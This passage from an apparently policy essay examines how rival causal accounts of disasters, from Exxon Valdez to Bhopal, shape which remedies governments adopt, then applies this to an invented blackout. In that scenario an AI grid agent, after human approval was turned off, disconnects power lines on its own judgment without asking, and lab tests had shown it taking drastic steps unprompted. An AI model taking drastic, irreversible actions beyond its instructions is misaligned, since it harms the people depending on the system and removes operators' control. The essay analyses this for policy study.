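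If the U.S. Congress had based its remedy on that story, it would have concentrated on captains and alcohol. The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* does contain such measures. It provides for reviewing mariners' alcohol and drug abuse when they apply for licences, suspending their licences, and removing a captain from command. It also lets the Coast Guard check mariners against the National Driver Register, as Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* notes.

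These provisions take up a few sections of a very long law. Other sections cover liability, a compensation fund, ship traffic control, crew numbers, plans for cleaning up spills, and penalties. The most famous provision requires new tankers to have double hulls, with a second layer of steel between the oil and the sea, and phases out older tankers with single hulls.

Like Nader's crashworthy car, the double hull was a way to limit the harm from a mistake that somebody would eventually make. It would not stop a captain from drinking, and it might not have prevented this spill. Henry Marcus, who chaired a National Research Council study of tanker design, said the impact was so great that "both hulls would have been punctured", according to *NRC* (1991), in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. The Coast Guard estimated that a double hull would have reduced the spill by up to 60 per cent. Both could be right,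 since a ship with two punctured hulls may still lose less oil than a single-hulled ship.

The official inquiries supported this way of thinking more than the popular story did. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) called captains and crews "only fallible human beings" and put the main cause in the system around them. It expected a catastrophic spill about once in every 11,600 voyages from Valdez, a rate at which American airlines would have had one or two major crashes every day. The commission thought aviation was safer because pilots share responsibility, controllers' instructions are mandatory, and the government enforces strict limits on working hours. Its recommendations included double hulls, mandatory traffic control and minimum crew levels.

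The National Transportation Safety Board also blamed several parties. *NTSB*, another *Oil & Gas Journal* report, lists the probable causes the board found: a tired third mate, a captain impaired by alcohol, Exxon's failure to provide a fit captain and a rested crew, the Coast Guard's poor traffic system, and a lack of effective pilot services.

Someone defending the fourth step could therefore argue that Congress did follow a causal story, the inquiries' story of system failure rather than the public's story of a drunken captain. The contents of the Act fit that reading fairly well. But the commission also concluded that "simple adherence to the original rules" would have prevented the disaster. Under the 1977 rules, tankers were supposed to slow down for ice and stay in their lanes, but shippers had stopped obeying the rules to save time, and the Coast Guard had stopped enforcing them.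 On that account, the most direct remedy was to enforce the existing rules. The system-failure story suggested at least half a dozen instruments, and it didn't require Congress to choose the double hull.

The Act's liability rules follow causal stories more closely. The owner or operator of a leaking tanker must pay unless it proves that the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war, the act of a third party, or a combination of these. An act of God must be a natural event so exceptional that due care could not have prevented its effects, so ice that a captain could have slowed down for would probably not qualify. The company's own employees do not count as third parties, so blaming a drunken captain is no defence. Congress decided in advance which stories could excuse a defendant from paying, as California later did when it barred companies from blaming an autonomous AI.

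### Solutions that wait for a problem

The history of the double hull supports a serious objection to the fourth step, namely that the policy instrument often comes before the disaster and the story. Kingdon's policy stream implies this order, because specialists develop remedies for years before anyone needs them. After a disaster, advocates describe whatever has happened as the problem their remedy would solve.

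Béland and Howlett, in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, use the term "instrument constituency" for people united by loyalty to a policy instrument. Members may include consultants, academics and civil servants who have built careers on designing and running the instrument. They promote it for many problems. Earlier researchers had found such groups behind emissions trading in Europe, and Béland and Howlett look for them in social insurance and pension reform. They acknowledge that the evidence so far comes from a few case studies.

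Environmentalists had promoted stronger tankers since well before the 1989 spill. They usually proposed a double bottom, which protects a ship's underside but not its sides. The League of Conservation Voters' *1974 Scorecard Vote* (1974) records that the House of Representatives voted 261 to 95 that year to keep a double-bottom requirement in a bill. *Doing something about oil spills* describes the Carter administration's call for double bottoms on new tankers of more than 20,000 tons. In 1978 the United States proposed a worldwide requirement at a conference in London, and only France supported it.

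Brock Adams, the American transportation secretary at the time of that defeat, was a senator by 1989 and proposed double hulls again after the Exxon Valdez spill. The Seattle Times' *Battle in Congress* (1989) reports that his amendment lost by 51 votes to 48 that August. The Senate did pass a measure requiring the Coast Guard to mandate double bottoms unless it could show within a year that they were unnecessary. A year later, the law required double hulls.

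A drunken captain plainly did not give Adams the idea. The objection also explains why the pairings in the table can mislead. If advocates choose a story to suit their remedy, stories and instruments will match after most disasters, even if the stories have no effect on what governments do. To show an effect, researchers would need to compare disasters where the same remedy was available but people accepted different causes.

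Still, having a remedy ready was not enough. Double bottoms were ready after the great spills of the 1970s, but Congress settled for a weaker rule about where ships should put their ballast tanks. A remedy also needs a plausible connection to the disaster. Advocates could not have used the Exxon Valdez spill to argue for gun control, for example. But the connection can be loose. In this case, advocates needed only to argue that accidents happen and that ships should be able to survive them.

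### Laws that suit several stories

Legislatures often pass several instruments together. The Oil Pollution Act included a remedy whether people blamed the captain, Exxon, the Coast Guard or the design of tankers. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), Boine criticizes the EU AI Act for combining what she thinks are several incompatible beliefs about what AI is and what harm it causes.

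Bundling makes the fourth step hard to test. If a law contains alcohol checks, liability and double hulls, supporters of almost any story can point to a section that confirms it. One solution is to compare what the provisions cost, since legislators can easily add a cheap measure to please somebody. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) estimated that replacing the world's single-hull tankers with double-hull ones and running them for twenty years would cost about $30 billion more than a single-hull fleet. Checking a mariner's driving record costs very little. By this measure, the popular story had little influence on the most important part of the law.

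Double hulls were the most expensive provision but not necessarily the most effective, at least at first. Oil spills in American waters declined between 1991 and 1995. The National Research Council concluded that double hulls could not have been responsible, because no old ships had to be retired until 1995. It attributed the decline partly to increased liability and to owners' greater awareness of what a spill would cost them. It still expected double hulls to reduce spills substantially once enough ships had them.

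Bundling remedies can also be sensible when the cause is uncertain. Johnson did not know what caused most car crashes, so it made sense to sign one law for vehicles and another for state programmes. A government in that position doesn't need to choose a single story unless it lacks the money or votes for several remedies.

### Cost, legal power and organised interests

Another objection is that the story matters less than who would have to pay and what the law allows. The courts that rejected American car standards were asking whether the agency had shown its rules to be practicable, not which account of road deaths was right.

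Oil companies and shipping nations had strong reasons to resist the tanker requirement. The Seattle Times counted more than $1.7 million in donations from oil companies involved in the Trans-Alaska Pipeline to candidates in the 1988 congressional elections. After the London conference, Congress had been reluctant to impose a cost on American ships that their foreign competitors would not face. In 1990 it addressed this by applying the requirement to foreign tankers in American waters as well.

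Opponents also had technical arguments. Retired Rear Admiral William Benkert, who led the Coast Guard's delegation in London, said that the Coast Guard's statistical case for double bottoms had been weak, partly because double bottoms do little in a collision. The Los Angeles Times' *Industry Balks at Proposed Tanker Law* reported that studies of double hulls still reached different conclusions in 1989. Legislators who doubted that a remedy would work could have voted against it regardless of what they thought had caused the spill.

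The public may also have lost interest before Congress settled the details. Moorman, a lawyer who reviewed the Oil Pollution Act, was surprised by how little coverage it received outside trade journals. May (1991), in *Reconsidering Policy Design*, argues that making policy is a different task when organised groups of citizens care about the subject. A story that dominates the news in the first month may have little effect on a committee of specialists a year later.

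These interests were also powerful in the 1970s, when they won, so their power alone cannot explain why they lost in 1990. The disaster evidently made a difference, but this supports the first step of the argument, that disasters can change the agenda, more than it supports the fourth. Congress might have required double hulls after any spill of that size in a place Americans thought of as wilderness, even if the captain had been sober.

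### Whether beliefs about causes change support for remedies

Surveys and experiments can separate stories from interests in a way that histories cannot. In *Obesity Metaphors* (2009), Barry, Brescoll and colleagues asked 1,009 Americans about sixteen policies and how far they agreed with seven explanations of the rise in obesity, such as personal failing, addiction, and manipulation by the food industry. People's explanations helped to predict which policies they supported, even after the researchers allowed for political views and health. The fourth step would lead us to expect this, but a survey cannot rule out that people who already dislike regulation prefer explanations that make it unnecessary.

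In an experiment with about 1,800 Americans, published in 2013, McGinty, Webster and Barry had some participants read a news story about a mass shooting by a person with a serious mental illness. These participants were more willing than those who read nothing to restrict access to guns for people with serious mental illness, and to ban large-capacity magazines for everyone. The first policy is aimed at the supposed cause, while the second would limit the damage whoever fired the gun. Because the comparison group didn't read about a shooting at all, the shooting itself may have affected readers' views more than the shooter's mental illness did.

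In the 2024 experiment on Republican leaders, blaming shootings on mental illness and crime did not change opinion on gun reform. This suggests that a new explanation does little when people already know which policy they favour. Few people have long-held, strong views about how to regulate AI, so causal stories might have more influence there. The experiments by Carro and Lagnado and by Nguyen and colleagues show how people divide blame after an AI does harm, but people who agree on blame can still want different laws. Someone who mostly blames the lab could want the law to make it get a licence, pay damages or stop selling the model.

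Legislators also respond to things other than public opinion, so even a large effect on opinion in an experiment would not show that Congress would act.

### What a story can rule out

The Exxon Valdez is a counterexample to the strongest version of the fourth step, that the accepted story determines the instrument. American car safety is evidence against the most sceptical version, that stories only justify what powerful people had already decided, because the focus on drivers helped carmakers avoid federal safety rules for decades and they lost that protection within about a year of Nader's book.

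The evidence fits the more modest claim that a causal story narrows the choice of remedies, mostly by making some look unreasonable. In Boine's example from AI policy, American officials came to describe competition with China as a new Cold War. Export controls and limits on investment then seemed natural, while cooperation on AI safety seemed naive. Boine relies on speeches and documents, so her evidence cannot show what officials would have done without the Cold War comparison. But it suggests how a story can remove some options from officials' serious discussion without determining which of the rest they adopt.

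Stories probably also influence whom a government regulates more than how. Once Americans had accepted that carmakers could prevent deaths, the government could reasonably have used standards, recalls or lawsuits, and courts and voters had much influence over which it chose. But it could hardly have used any of these against carmakers while insisting that only drivers could prevent deaths.

This makes the fifth step less dependent on the fourth than it first appears, because the fifth is mainly about whether new rules fall on labs or deployers. The tanker case is still a reason for caution, since the popular story was about the captain but the most expensive rule fell on shipowners. Exxon employed the captain, though, so blaming him never cleared the company. Labs and deployers, by contrast, are often separate companies, so blaming one may do a lot to protect the other.

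## Framing contests: what decides which account wins

If a lab and an electricity company both give true accounts of the same blackout, truth alone cannot settle which account officials act on. Crisis scholars call the struggle between such accounts a framing contest. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) write in *Conclusions* that people argue about how serious the event was, who is responsible and what should change, as well as what caused it. A company that persuades everyone the event was minor may never have to argue about its cause.

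### Incident, threat or opportunity

In a 2009 article that drew on fifteen cases, the same three political scientists distinguished three ways to frame a crisis. People who call it an unfortunate incident regard it as sad but exceptional, and see no reason to change policy. People who call it a threat accept that it was serious, but think the existing arrangements are sound and need defending. People who call it an opportunity think it exposed faults in those arrangements that need correcting. The nuclear industry used the incident frame when it argued that the backup systems at Three Mile Island had worked.

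Boin and ‘t Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform?*, place accounts of a crisis on a scale from exogenous to endogenous. An exogenous account puts the cause outside the control of the people in charge, such as in the weather, a foreign power, world markets or another agency. An endogenous account treats the crisis as a symptom of something wrong with the system they run. Office-holders usually prefer exogenous accounts, which let them blame junior staff, other organisations, enemies, head offices or international bodies. These accounts also weaken the case for reform, because there is little point in reforming an organisation that did not cause the trouble.

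Critics can demand that office-holders resign, try only to damage their reputations, or hold back. Office-holders can deny fault or admit it, and the better choice depends on what they expect their critics to do. A minister who admits a mistake before anyone has proved it may look strong and fair, but has less to gain from admitting it if opponents will attack whatever happens.

Defenders of existing policy face a similar choice. They can refuse any change, or concede a small one and hope that it satisfies people. Boin and colleagues describe leaders who publicly promise to learn the lessons, then use their procedural powers to delay change. After West German terrorists seized their country's embassy in Stockholm in 1975, Swedish police wanted much stronger counter-terrorism forces. Prime Minister Olof Palme put them off with a largely symbolic change that wrote existing practice into law.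 It helped him that the attackers were foreigners trying to put pressure on a foreign government.

Birkland and Nath pointed out in 2000 that organised groups answer a company's account of a disaster with one of their own. This can happen only where such groups exist, as environmental groups did after the Exxon Valdez spill. If a company's customers and victims have never met each other, its account may go unchallenged for a while.

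### What happened after fourteen crises

The 2008 chapter compares fourteen crises and rates each one's effect on the leaders involved and on policy. The table below combines the two ratings.

| | Reform of a policy area, or more | Minor changes or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders damaged | Madrid train bombings; Swedish response to the 2004 tsunami; Dutroux child abuse case in Belgium; Hurricane Katrina; contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Canada | Dioxin in Belgian food; loss of the space shuttle Challenger |
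| Leaders escaped | Norwegian response to the tsunami | Finnish response to the tsunami; loss of the space shuttle Columbia; Stockholm embassy siege; collapse of a banquet hall in Israel |
| Leaders strengthened | September 11 attacks | Elbe floods in Germany |

Reform followed five of the seven crises that damaged leaders and only one of the five in which leaders escaped damage. Perhaps people who come to believe that the government was at fault want new rules as well as new leaders. But a worse failure could both damage leaders and lead to reform, even if framing had no effect. The Spanish case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reform was the withdrawal of troops from Iraq, which the opposition had promised before the bombings.

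What leaders said about blame did not predict how they fared. The tsunami of December 2004 killed many Scandinavian tourists, and the governments of Sweden, Finland and Norway all responded badly. Finnish and Norwegian leaders admitted errors and got off lightly, while Swedish leaders tried to deflect blame and suffered for it. Honesty seemed to help in these cases, but opposition leaders who held back from blaming the government had mixed results. Edmund Stoiber, the challenger for the German chancellorship in 2002, did not attack the government over the Elbe floods and lost an election he had been expected to win. Spain's opposition leader also held back after the Madrid bombings, and his party won.

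The nature of the event seems to matter more, because it limits what anyone can plausibly say. NASA could hardly deny serious errors after it lost a second space shuttle. Belgian police had failed to investigate Marc Dutroux, a convicted rapist, quickly and methodically when children started disappearing, and nobody could pass that off as bad luck. After an attack by foreign terrorists or a flood that starts with heavy rain upstream, critics have a much harder time showing that the government could have prevented the disaster, and in the first days they also risk looking unpatriotic or heartless.

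The timing of a crisis also appears to affect how leaders fare. Boin and colleagues suggest that parties fight harder over a crisis when an election is near. Sweden's prime minister was mid-term when the tsunami struck, and he later recovered politically. A leader who has just taken office has less of a record to defend and may welcome an investigation of the previous government. Taking office can also quickly change a party's view of an inquiry. Belgian opposition parties called for a wide parliamentary investigation of the dioxin affair, won the election, and within weeks were trying to narrow it.

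Boin and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a crisis intensifies the tone journalists already take towards a leader but seldom reverses it. If they are right, much of the contest is decided before the disaster happens. A company that newspapers already distrust will find it hard to persuade them that the disaster was bad luck.

These findings rest on very few cases, which were not drawn as a sample. The scholars who wrote the case studies used their own frameworks, and Boin and colleagues say the cases do not allow systematic comparison or firm conclusions. The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. For example, the Columbia inquiry gets the highest mark for its effect on policy in one of their comparisons, while another describes the changes after the same disaster as fine-tuning.

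### Winning because the account is true

Researchers usually know which account won before they try to explain why. Boin and 't Hart list four factors in a frame's success: its quality, its fit with the circumstances, the skill of the people who present it and how audiences receive it. An observer can find all four in almost any winner afterwards. A study of framing may also credit rhetoric when an account won because the evidence supported it.

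The Madrid bombings show how hard it is to tell whether framing decided an outcome. Bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people on 11 March 2004, three days before a national election. The government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, but evidence soon pointed to Islamist militants, and the governing party lost. The simplest explanation is that the government's account was false and people found out before they voted. One could also say that the government's frame failed or that its opponents had a better one, though the opposition leader had barely attacked.

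Evidence probably has the most influence on which immediate cause people accept, as the investigation of TWA Flight 800 suggested. Boin and colleagues observe that after a technological failure, experts often find the broken part and the operator who last touched it very quickly. A framing contest may therefore have little effect on what people believe about that cause, but a large effect on whether anyone asks why the part was in use or why the operator was tired.

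### The press and Congress after Columbine

Different institutions can settle on different accounts of the same event. Lawrence and Birkland (2004), in *Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety*, compared news coverage of the Columbine shootings with Congress's legislative response. Both concentrated on gun control, but otherwise they differed substantially on what kind of problem the shootings represented and how to deal with it.

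Lawrence and Birkland attribute the divergence to the different structures and incentives of the two institutions. A newspaper can run a story about violent films without proposing anything, whereas a member of Congress needs a bill and the votes to pass it. The gap grew when prominent politicians encouraged journalists to follow story lines that had little to do with the legislation moving through Congress. This helps explain why speeches in Congress closely resembled the news but the bills did not. If the Kansans who told Haider-Markel and Joslyn that parents were most to blame were typical, the public held a third view.

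Columbine received more coverage, across a wider range of issues, than any school violence before it or in the following decade, but *Media framing and policy change after Columbine* (2009) found that the attention had only a limited effect on public opinion and policy.

Mass shootings lead state legislators to propose more gun bills, even when neither party's account of the cause has won. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, estimate that one mass shooting leads to 15 per cent more firearm bills in that state over the next year, and that the effect is larger when the media cover the shooting more. In The Fulcrum, researchers who had studied such bills describe mass shootings as an opportunity for each party to propose policies that already fit its ideology. Politicians who favour looser rules, for example, argue that armed citizens could have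 stopped the killer.

After an AI disaster, the lab's account might similarly lose in the newspapers, where the model is the interesting part of the story, but win in a legislative committee whose members mostly know about electricity. A court would consider only the parties to the case.

### What official inquiries can do

An official inquiry is often the closest thing to an impartial judgment between rival accounts of a disaster. Boin and colleagues compared eight inquiries and found that five had some effect on policy and three had none. The form of the inquiry does not explain the difference. Judges led the inquiries into both Walkerton's contaminated water and the banquet hall collapse in Israel. The Walkerton inquiry criticised everyone involved, especially the environment ministry, and had a large effect on how Ontario regulated water. The Israeli inquiry was highly critical of the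 building codes and of earlier failures to reform them, but policy did not change, perhaps because security and defence left policymakers little attention for other issues.

Governments can influence the result by choosing who investigates. Most of the governments in the comparison preferred judges and technical experts to members of parliament, who are more likely to target ministers. Experts tend to write about regulation, management and culture, and to leave political responsibility to others. They also struggle to work across disciplines. Boin and colleagues describe a temptation to let engineers study the technology, psychologists study human error and political scientists study whatever remains. A cause that lies in the connection between a machine and the organisation using it could easily get too little attention.

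Boin and colleagues consider three hypotheses about how an inquiry's independence affects its influence. The intuitive one is that more independent inquiries have more influence. Another is that independence makes no difference, because so much else is going on after a crisis. The third is that independence reduces influence, because a detached group of experts has few allies when lobbyists target its recommendations. The eight cases they studied don't show which is right.

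Of these inquiries, only the commission on the September 11 attacks met open and persistent obstruction, although Boin and colleagues warn that a government can welcome an inquiry in public and still resist it quietly. President Bush and his staff tried to prevent the commission, and people also fought over its access to information. Bush gave way when resistance started to make him look like part of the problem, and then used the commission to his own advantage.

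### National habits of inquiry

Countries also differ in what they accept as a convincing explanation. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science and politics, calls these shared expectations a country's civic epistemology. In *Restoring reason*, she compares how Britain, the United States and India each looked for the causes of a national disaster.

The British case is BSE, or mad cow disease, which had affected 160,000 cattle by 1996. The agriculture ministry and a small group of trusted experts had assured the public that the risk to people was too small to worry about. In March 1996 the government announced ten deaths from a new human form of the disease. The Labour government elected the following year ordered a full inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. In his 2000 report, Phillips criticised the ministry's secrecy and its failure to take obvious precautions.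 He was much gentler with individual officials who had made honest mistakes, and wrote that anyone "hoping to find villains or scapegoats" "should go away disappointed". The government later abolished the ministry.

In Jasanoff's account, the British trust experienced public servants and ask whether they used common sense. Americans start from distrust, so they look for an analysis that seems impartial. The September 11 commission had members from both parties and reached unanimous conclusions by avoiding subjects that would have divided them. It blamed a "failure of imagination", but then described a failure of management, listing four fairly standard steps of analysis that the government's counter-terrorism centre had neglected. The main remedy was a single director of intelligence, which both parties quickly supported.

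After the Bhopal gas leak, India never held an inquiry that all sides accepted. The government, Union Carbide and the survivors each relied on their own experts or their own experience, and none could get the others to accept their findings. Jasanoff sees some value in the lack of an agreed account, because it has kept people from forgetting. Twenty years later, survivors could still win concessions from the government by going on hunger strike.

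With one disaster per country, the comparison can't easily separate national habits from the nature of the event. Hijackers attacked the United States on purpose, so the commission did not have to decide whether anyone had meant to do harm. British officials dealt with a cattle disease that spread for a decade, which gave them far more time to make mistakes than Indian officials had on the night of the leak. Jasanoff also acknowledges dissent within each country. The American judge Richard Posner opposed having a single intelligence director and wanted narrower measures, such as secure cockpit doors and better screening. The comparison is still a useful warning about AI, because one model can cause similar harm in several countries at once. A British inquiry might ask whether the lab had ignored an obvious precaution, while an American one might look for a warning that had not reached the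 right officials.

### Three routes to reform

Winning the argument about a crisis does not guarantee reform. Boin and 't Hart call the belief that crises bring renewal the crisis-reform thesis, and warn that research has not confirmed it. Crises often come before policy change, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Boin and 't Hart describe three scripts that might lead from a crisis to reform.

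In the learning script, politicians agree to leave the subject alone for a time while experts establish what happened, and the government then acts on their findings. The Netherlands did roughly this after the North Sea flooded the province of Zeeland in 1953, and built a large and expensive system of sea defences. Learning this way takes patience, and a government under pressure may prefer to act at once on the apparent lesson of a single event. Boin and 't Hart call this over-learning. The lesson may be wrong, or may apply only to a disaster exactly like the last one.

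Another script is exploitation. Leaders use the crisis to push through a policy they have long wanted, and they exaggerate the faults of the old one to do it. Boin and 't Hart cite Germany's turn away from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Nothing had gone wrong at a German reactor, but the supporters of nuclear power were already losing credibility, and their opponents had an alternative ready that almost everyone could accept. Leaders who try this need a detailed programme, plenty of resources, powerful allies and a sympathetic public, and they rarely have all four. They may also antagonise people whose cooperation they will need for years.

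In the blame-game script, reform happens without anyone intending it. Politicians trying to escape blame promise changes without much idea of how to carry them out, and some of the promises become policy. Boin and 't Hart think such "accidental reform" is the most likely result after a bitter crisis. This is a guess about COVID-19, and they say elsewhere in the article that they make no claim about how common each script is. But it fits Kingdon's picture of remedies waiting for a problem, since a politician who needs to announce something quickly will take whatever proposal is already available.

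The blame-game script also complicates the argument that the winning account determines the remedy, because an office-holder may adopt a reform to change the subject. The remedy then depends more on the office-holder's fear of blame than on anyone's account of the cause.

### Who holds the evidence after an AI disaster

After the blackout, the lab and the electricity company would each hold part of the evidence, but the lab would probably be in the stronger position. Most of the people best able to explain the agent's behaviour would work at the lab. If the model ran on the lab's servers, the lab might also have the fullest record of what the agent read and did. The electricity company could not show whether the lab had seen the same behaviour before.

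The BSE case suggests that an account can last for years when its author controls the evidence. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both the beef industry and food safety, and it limited what people could learn about the disease, partly to protect exports. Hardly anyone else could check its reassurances, so outsiders were unable to contradict them until people began to die. The government in Madrid also had the advantages of office, but its account collapsed in three days because the police found evidence that did not fit it and the news got out.

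A lab could share some evidence and still control the argument. Publishing the agent's logs would make the lab look open and show each step the agent took. But investigators would need emails, test reports and meeting minutes to learn why the lab released the model after a worrying test, or why a salesperson told the electricity company that the model was ready for a control room. If they had only the logs, they would probably describe the agent's last few minutes in detail but have little to report about the year before.

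Legal risk gives companies a reason not to create such documents. A careful company needs its engineers to warn it if the model takes drastic steps, but a victim's lawyer could use a written warning against the company. After the disaster, lawyers may advise staff to write less and may run the internal investigation themselves, partly to keep it confidential. Boin and 't Hart note that organisations afraid of bad publicity are unlikely to encourage a thorough search for what went wrong. Fear of liability can affect governments too, and Jasanoff thinks it had something to do with India's failure to establish an authoritative account of Bhopal. A settlement can then end the lawsuit before a court has established the facts, as happened with Bhopal.

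An official inquiry could overcome much of this if it had the power to demand documents and question staff under oath. It would also need to act quickly, because companies routinely update models and delete logs. The version that cut the power might no longer be in use a few months later. Investigators would want a preserved copy with the same instructions and permissions, and someone outside the lab who knew how to run it. President Bush gave way to the September 11 commission because obstruction was eroding his public support. A lab that sells mainly to other businesses might face less of that pressure, particularly if its customers also preferred a quiet settlement.

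The first account would come long before any of this work was finished. Journalists would want an explanation on the first day, and the lab or the electricity company could supply one before most people understood what an AI agent was. Speaking before knowing what happened is risky, as the Spanish government discovered, but the risk to a company is smaller if nobody outside it can check its account. By the time an inquiry reported, a legislature might already have passed a law based on the first account, and members who had voted for the law would have their own reasons to keep believing that account.

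## What labs, deployers and advocates would say caused an AI catastrophe

The blackout in the earlier examples and the details that follow are imaginary. Every party can use these details to say something true, as every party could with the facts of Bhopal.

### An invented blackout

An electricity company runs its grid with an AI agent it built on a lab's model. The lab's terms of use forbid customers from letting the model control critical infrastructure without human supervision. At first an engineer approves each switching operation. The approvals slow the agent down, so after a few months managers turn off the approval step.

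The lab had tested the model in simulated emergencies before releasing it. In some of them, the model took drastic steps without checking with anyone, and the lab described this in one paragraph of a long technical document. A few months after release, the model misread a vague instruction at a water company and shut down the pumps. Nobody was harmed. The water company told neither the lab nor the government, because no law required anyone to report such incidents.

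During a heatwave, a contractor in the electricity company's control room tells the agent to take the load off the northern lines before the evening peak, meaning that it should reroute some of the power. The agent disconnects the lines instead, the rest of the network overloads, and the region loses power for three days. Four hundred people die, many in overheated homes and others because their medical equipment stops working.

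Suppose, optimistically, that everyone accepts these facts within a few weeks. People could still explain the deaths in at least six ways.

| Account | Who would give it | Type of cause | Who is to blame | Instruments it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | The lab | Inadvertent (a careless user) | The contractor, and the company that allowed a forbidden use | Training and penalties for users |
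| Faulty deployment | The lab | Inadvertent (negligence) | The electricity company | Safety rules and inspections for deployers |
| Unforeseeable behaviour | The lab | Accident | Nobody | Relief payments, insurance, research |
| Defective model, poor warnings | The electricity company | Inadvertent (negligence) | The lab | Product liability, compulsory disclosure of test results |
| Dangerous capability | Advocates of limits on frontier AI | Inadvertent (a side effect of building such models) | The labs that build them | Licensing, or a cap or pause on training |
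| Ordinary negligence | Corporate-accountability advocates | Inadvertent, perhaps close to intent | Both companies and their managers | Liability, inspection, compulsory incident reports |

Five of the six accounts describe an inadvertent cause, so most of the parties would agree about what type of disaster this was but disagree about whose carelessness mattered.

### The lab's accounts

The lab could first say that someone had used its model in a way the terms forbade. OpenAI made a similar point in April 2026, when families sued it over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The shooter had used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the company cited in response its "zero tolerance" policy for using its tools to assist in violence.

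After the blackout, the terms of use would be the lab's best evidence of misuse. But "misuse" suggests an intent to harm, and the contractor only typed an unclear sentence. A ban in the terms also means little if nobody enforces it. If the model ran on the lab's own servers, people would ask why the lab had not noticed a customer using it to switch power lines.

The lab would have a stronger case if it blamed faulty deployment. The managers turned off the approval step, and an engineer who saw that the agent was about to disconnect those lines would probably have stopped it. That explanation is also easy to follow. The developer of the sepsis model made a similar argument.

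The managers' decision was easy to predict, which weakens the lab's account. Companies buy agents largely to save staff time, and an engineer who has to approve two hundred operations a day may soon approve them without reading them. A lab that relied on the approval step would have to explain why it expected customers to keep it.

A lab can also point to what its model did right and to problems that existed beforehand. In November 2025 OpenAI responded to a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had coached 16-year-old Adam Raine to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company denied that the chatbot had caused his death, saying that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

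After the blackout, the lab would similarly list every time the agent had been cautious, and mention the heat and the age of the power lines. Such a list can backfire. If the agent had asked the control room to clarify instructions forty times that summer, people would want to know why it acted on this one without asking.

Finally, the lab could say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. OpenAI made a similar argument after a woman sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said that it could not have known what he planned and that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

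In the blackout, the lab could say that no AI agent had ever brought down a grid. The obvious reply would be to cite the lab's own test results. The lab would then have to argue that a simulated emergency is too unlike a real one to count as a warning. Even then, courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

Calling the behaviour unforeseeable would also conflict with the lab's other accounts. A lab's terms of use forbid unsupervised control because the lab expects that it could go wrong. Lawyers can offer inconsistent defences and let the court choose between them, but a journalist would quote the terms of use alongside the lab's claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

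### The electricity company's account

The electricity company would say that it bought a defective product from a seller who failed to warn it. Its best evidence would be the paragraph in the lab's technical document about drastic steps, which would show that the lab knew about the behaviour and disclosed it where few customers would look.

Deployers have blamed their suppliers before, as the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* did over its invented authors. Victims and governments have developed the argument further in lawsuits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge families who sued in April accused OpenAI of negligence and of providing a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. In June, Florida became the first American state to sue the company. According to Bond, the state says OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and did not warn users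 that it could be dangerous. An electricity company that wanted the lab to pay for the blackout could make the same two claims.

To show that the model was defective, the company could give the contractor's instruction to several rival models and count how many asked what it meant. If it argued that the warnings were inadequate, it would also have to persuade people that a better warning would have changed its own behaviour, which is hard for a company that had already ignored the terms of use. Its best reply is that customers learn very little from a general ban, which a lab may include mainly to protect itself in court. Managers deciding whether they still needed an engineer would have learned much more from a figure for how often the model took drastic steps.

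The approval step, the strongest point in the lab's account, is the weakest in this one. Even a defective agent would have done little damage if an engineer had been checking its work. People would also ask what tests the company ran before giving the agent control of a power grid.

Both companies might be tempted to blame the contractor, as the safety driver was blamed for the Uber crash. That would be a poor explanation, because people in control rooms give unclear instructions all the time, and a system is unsafe if one such instruction can lead it to kill hundreds of people.

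### Advocates of limits on frontier AI

Some advocates want governments to limit how capable AI models become, or how quickly. They would give a capability account of the disaster, attributing it to what the model itself was able or inclined to do.

Advocates have warned for years that labs are building systems they may not be able to control. In March 2023 an open letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk and other technology executives, called for a moratorium on new language models. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) quotes the letter's concern about losing "control of our civilization".

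After the blackout, these advocates would stress that the model had behaved in much the same way in the lab's tests, at the water company and on the grid, under different operators and instructions. By Hanley's standard of stability, that points to the model as the cause. They would also argue that regulating training is more practical than regulating deployment. Thousands of organisations deploy AI agents, and some will always turn off an approval step, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a licence or cap on training would cover every deployment at once.

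Their opponents could reply that the model wasn't capable enough. A better one might have noticed that the instruction had two meanings and asked the contractor which was right, so the remedy would be a more advanced model. Advocates of limits can answer that the agent was not only able to work out how to disconnect the lines but also inclined to do so without asking, and that a more capable model won't necessarily be more cautious. That is fair, but it supports better training and testing at least as well as a cap.

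Four hundred deaths would be terrible, but governments have dealt with comparable disasters through ordinary safety regulation. Someone who fears for civilisation would have to persuade people that the same fault could lead to something far worse. A cap on training would also prevent many harmless uses of AI, even though giving one engineer a veto would probably have been enough to prevent this blackout.

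### Corporate-accountability advocates

Corporate-accountability advocates would see the blackout as much like Bhopal, and would think it hardly mattered that the product was an AI model. Managers switched off a safety measure to save time, and a company sold a product despite worrying test results.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) has treated Tumbler Ridge this way. When it hired lawyers in July 2026 to pursue OpenAI, it presented the step as a continuation of its lawsuits against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies, and said it wanted money towards a new school. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in a government statement about online harms that the biggest technology companies had had "free rein" for too long. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also complained to Bond that the only people examining the safety systems were those who made money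 from the technology.

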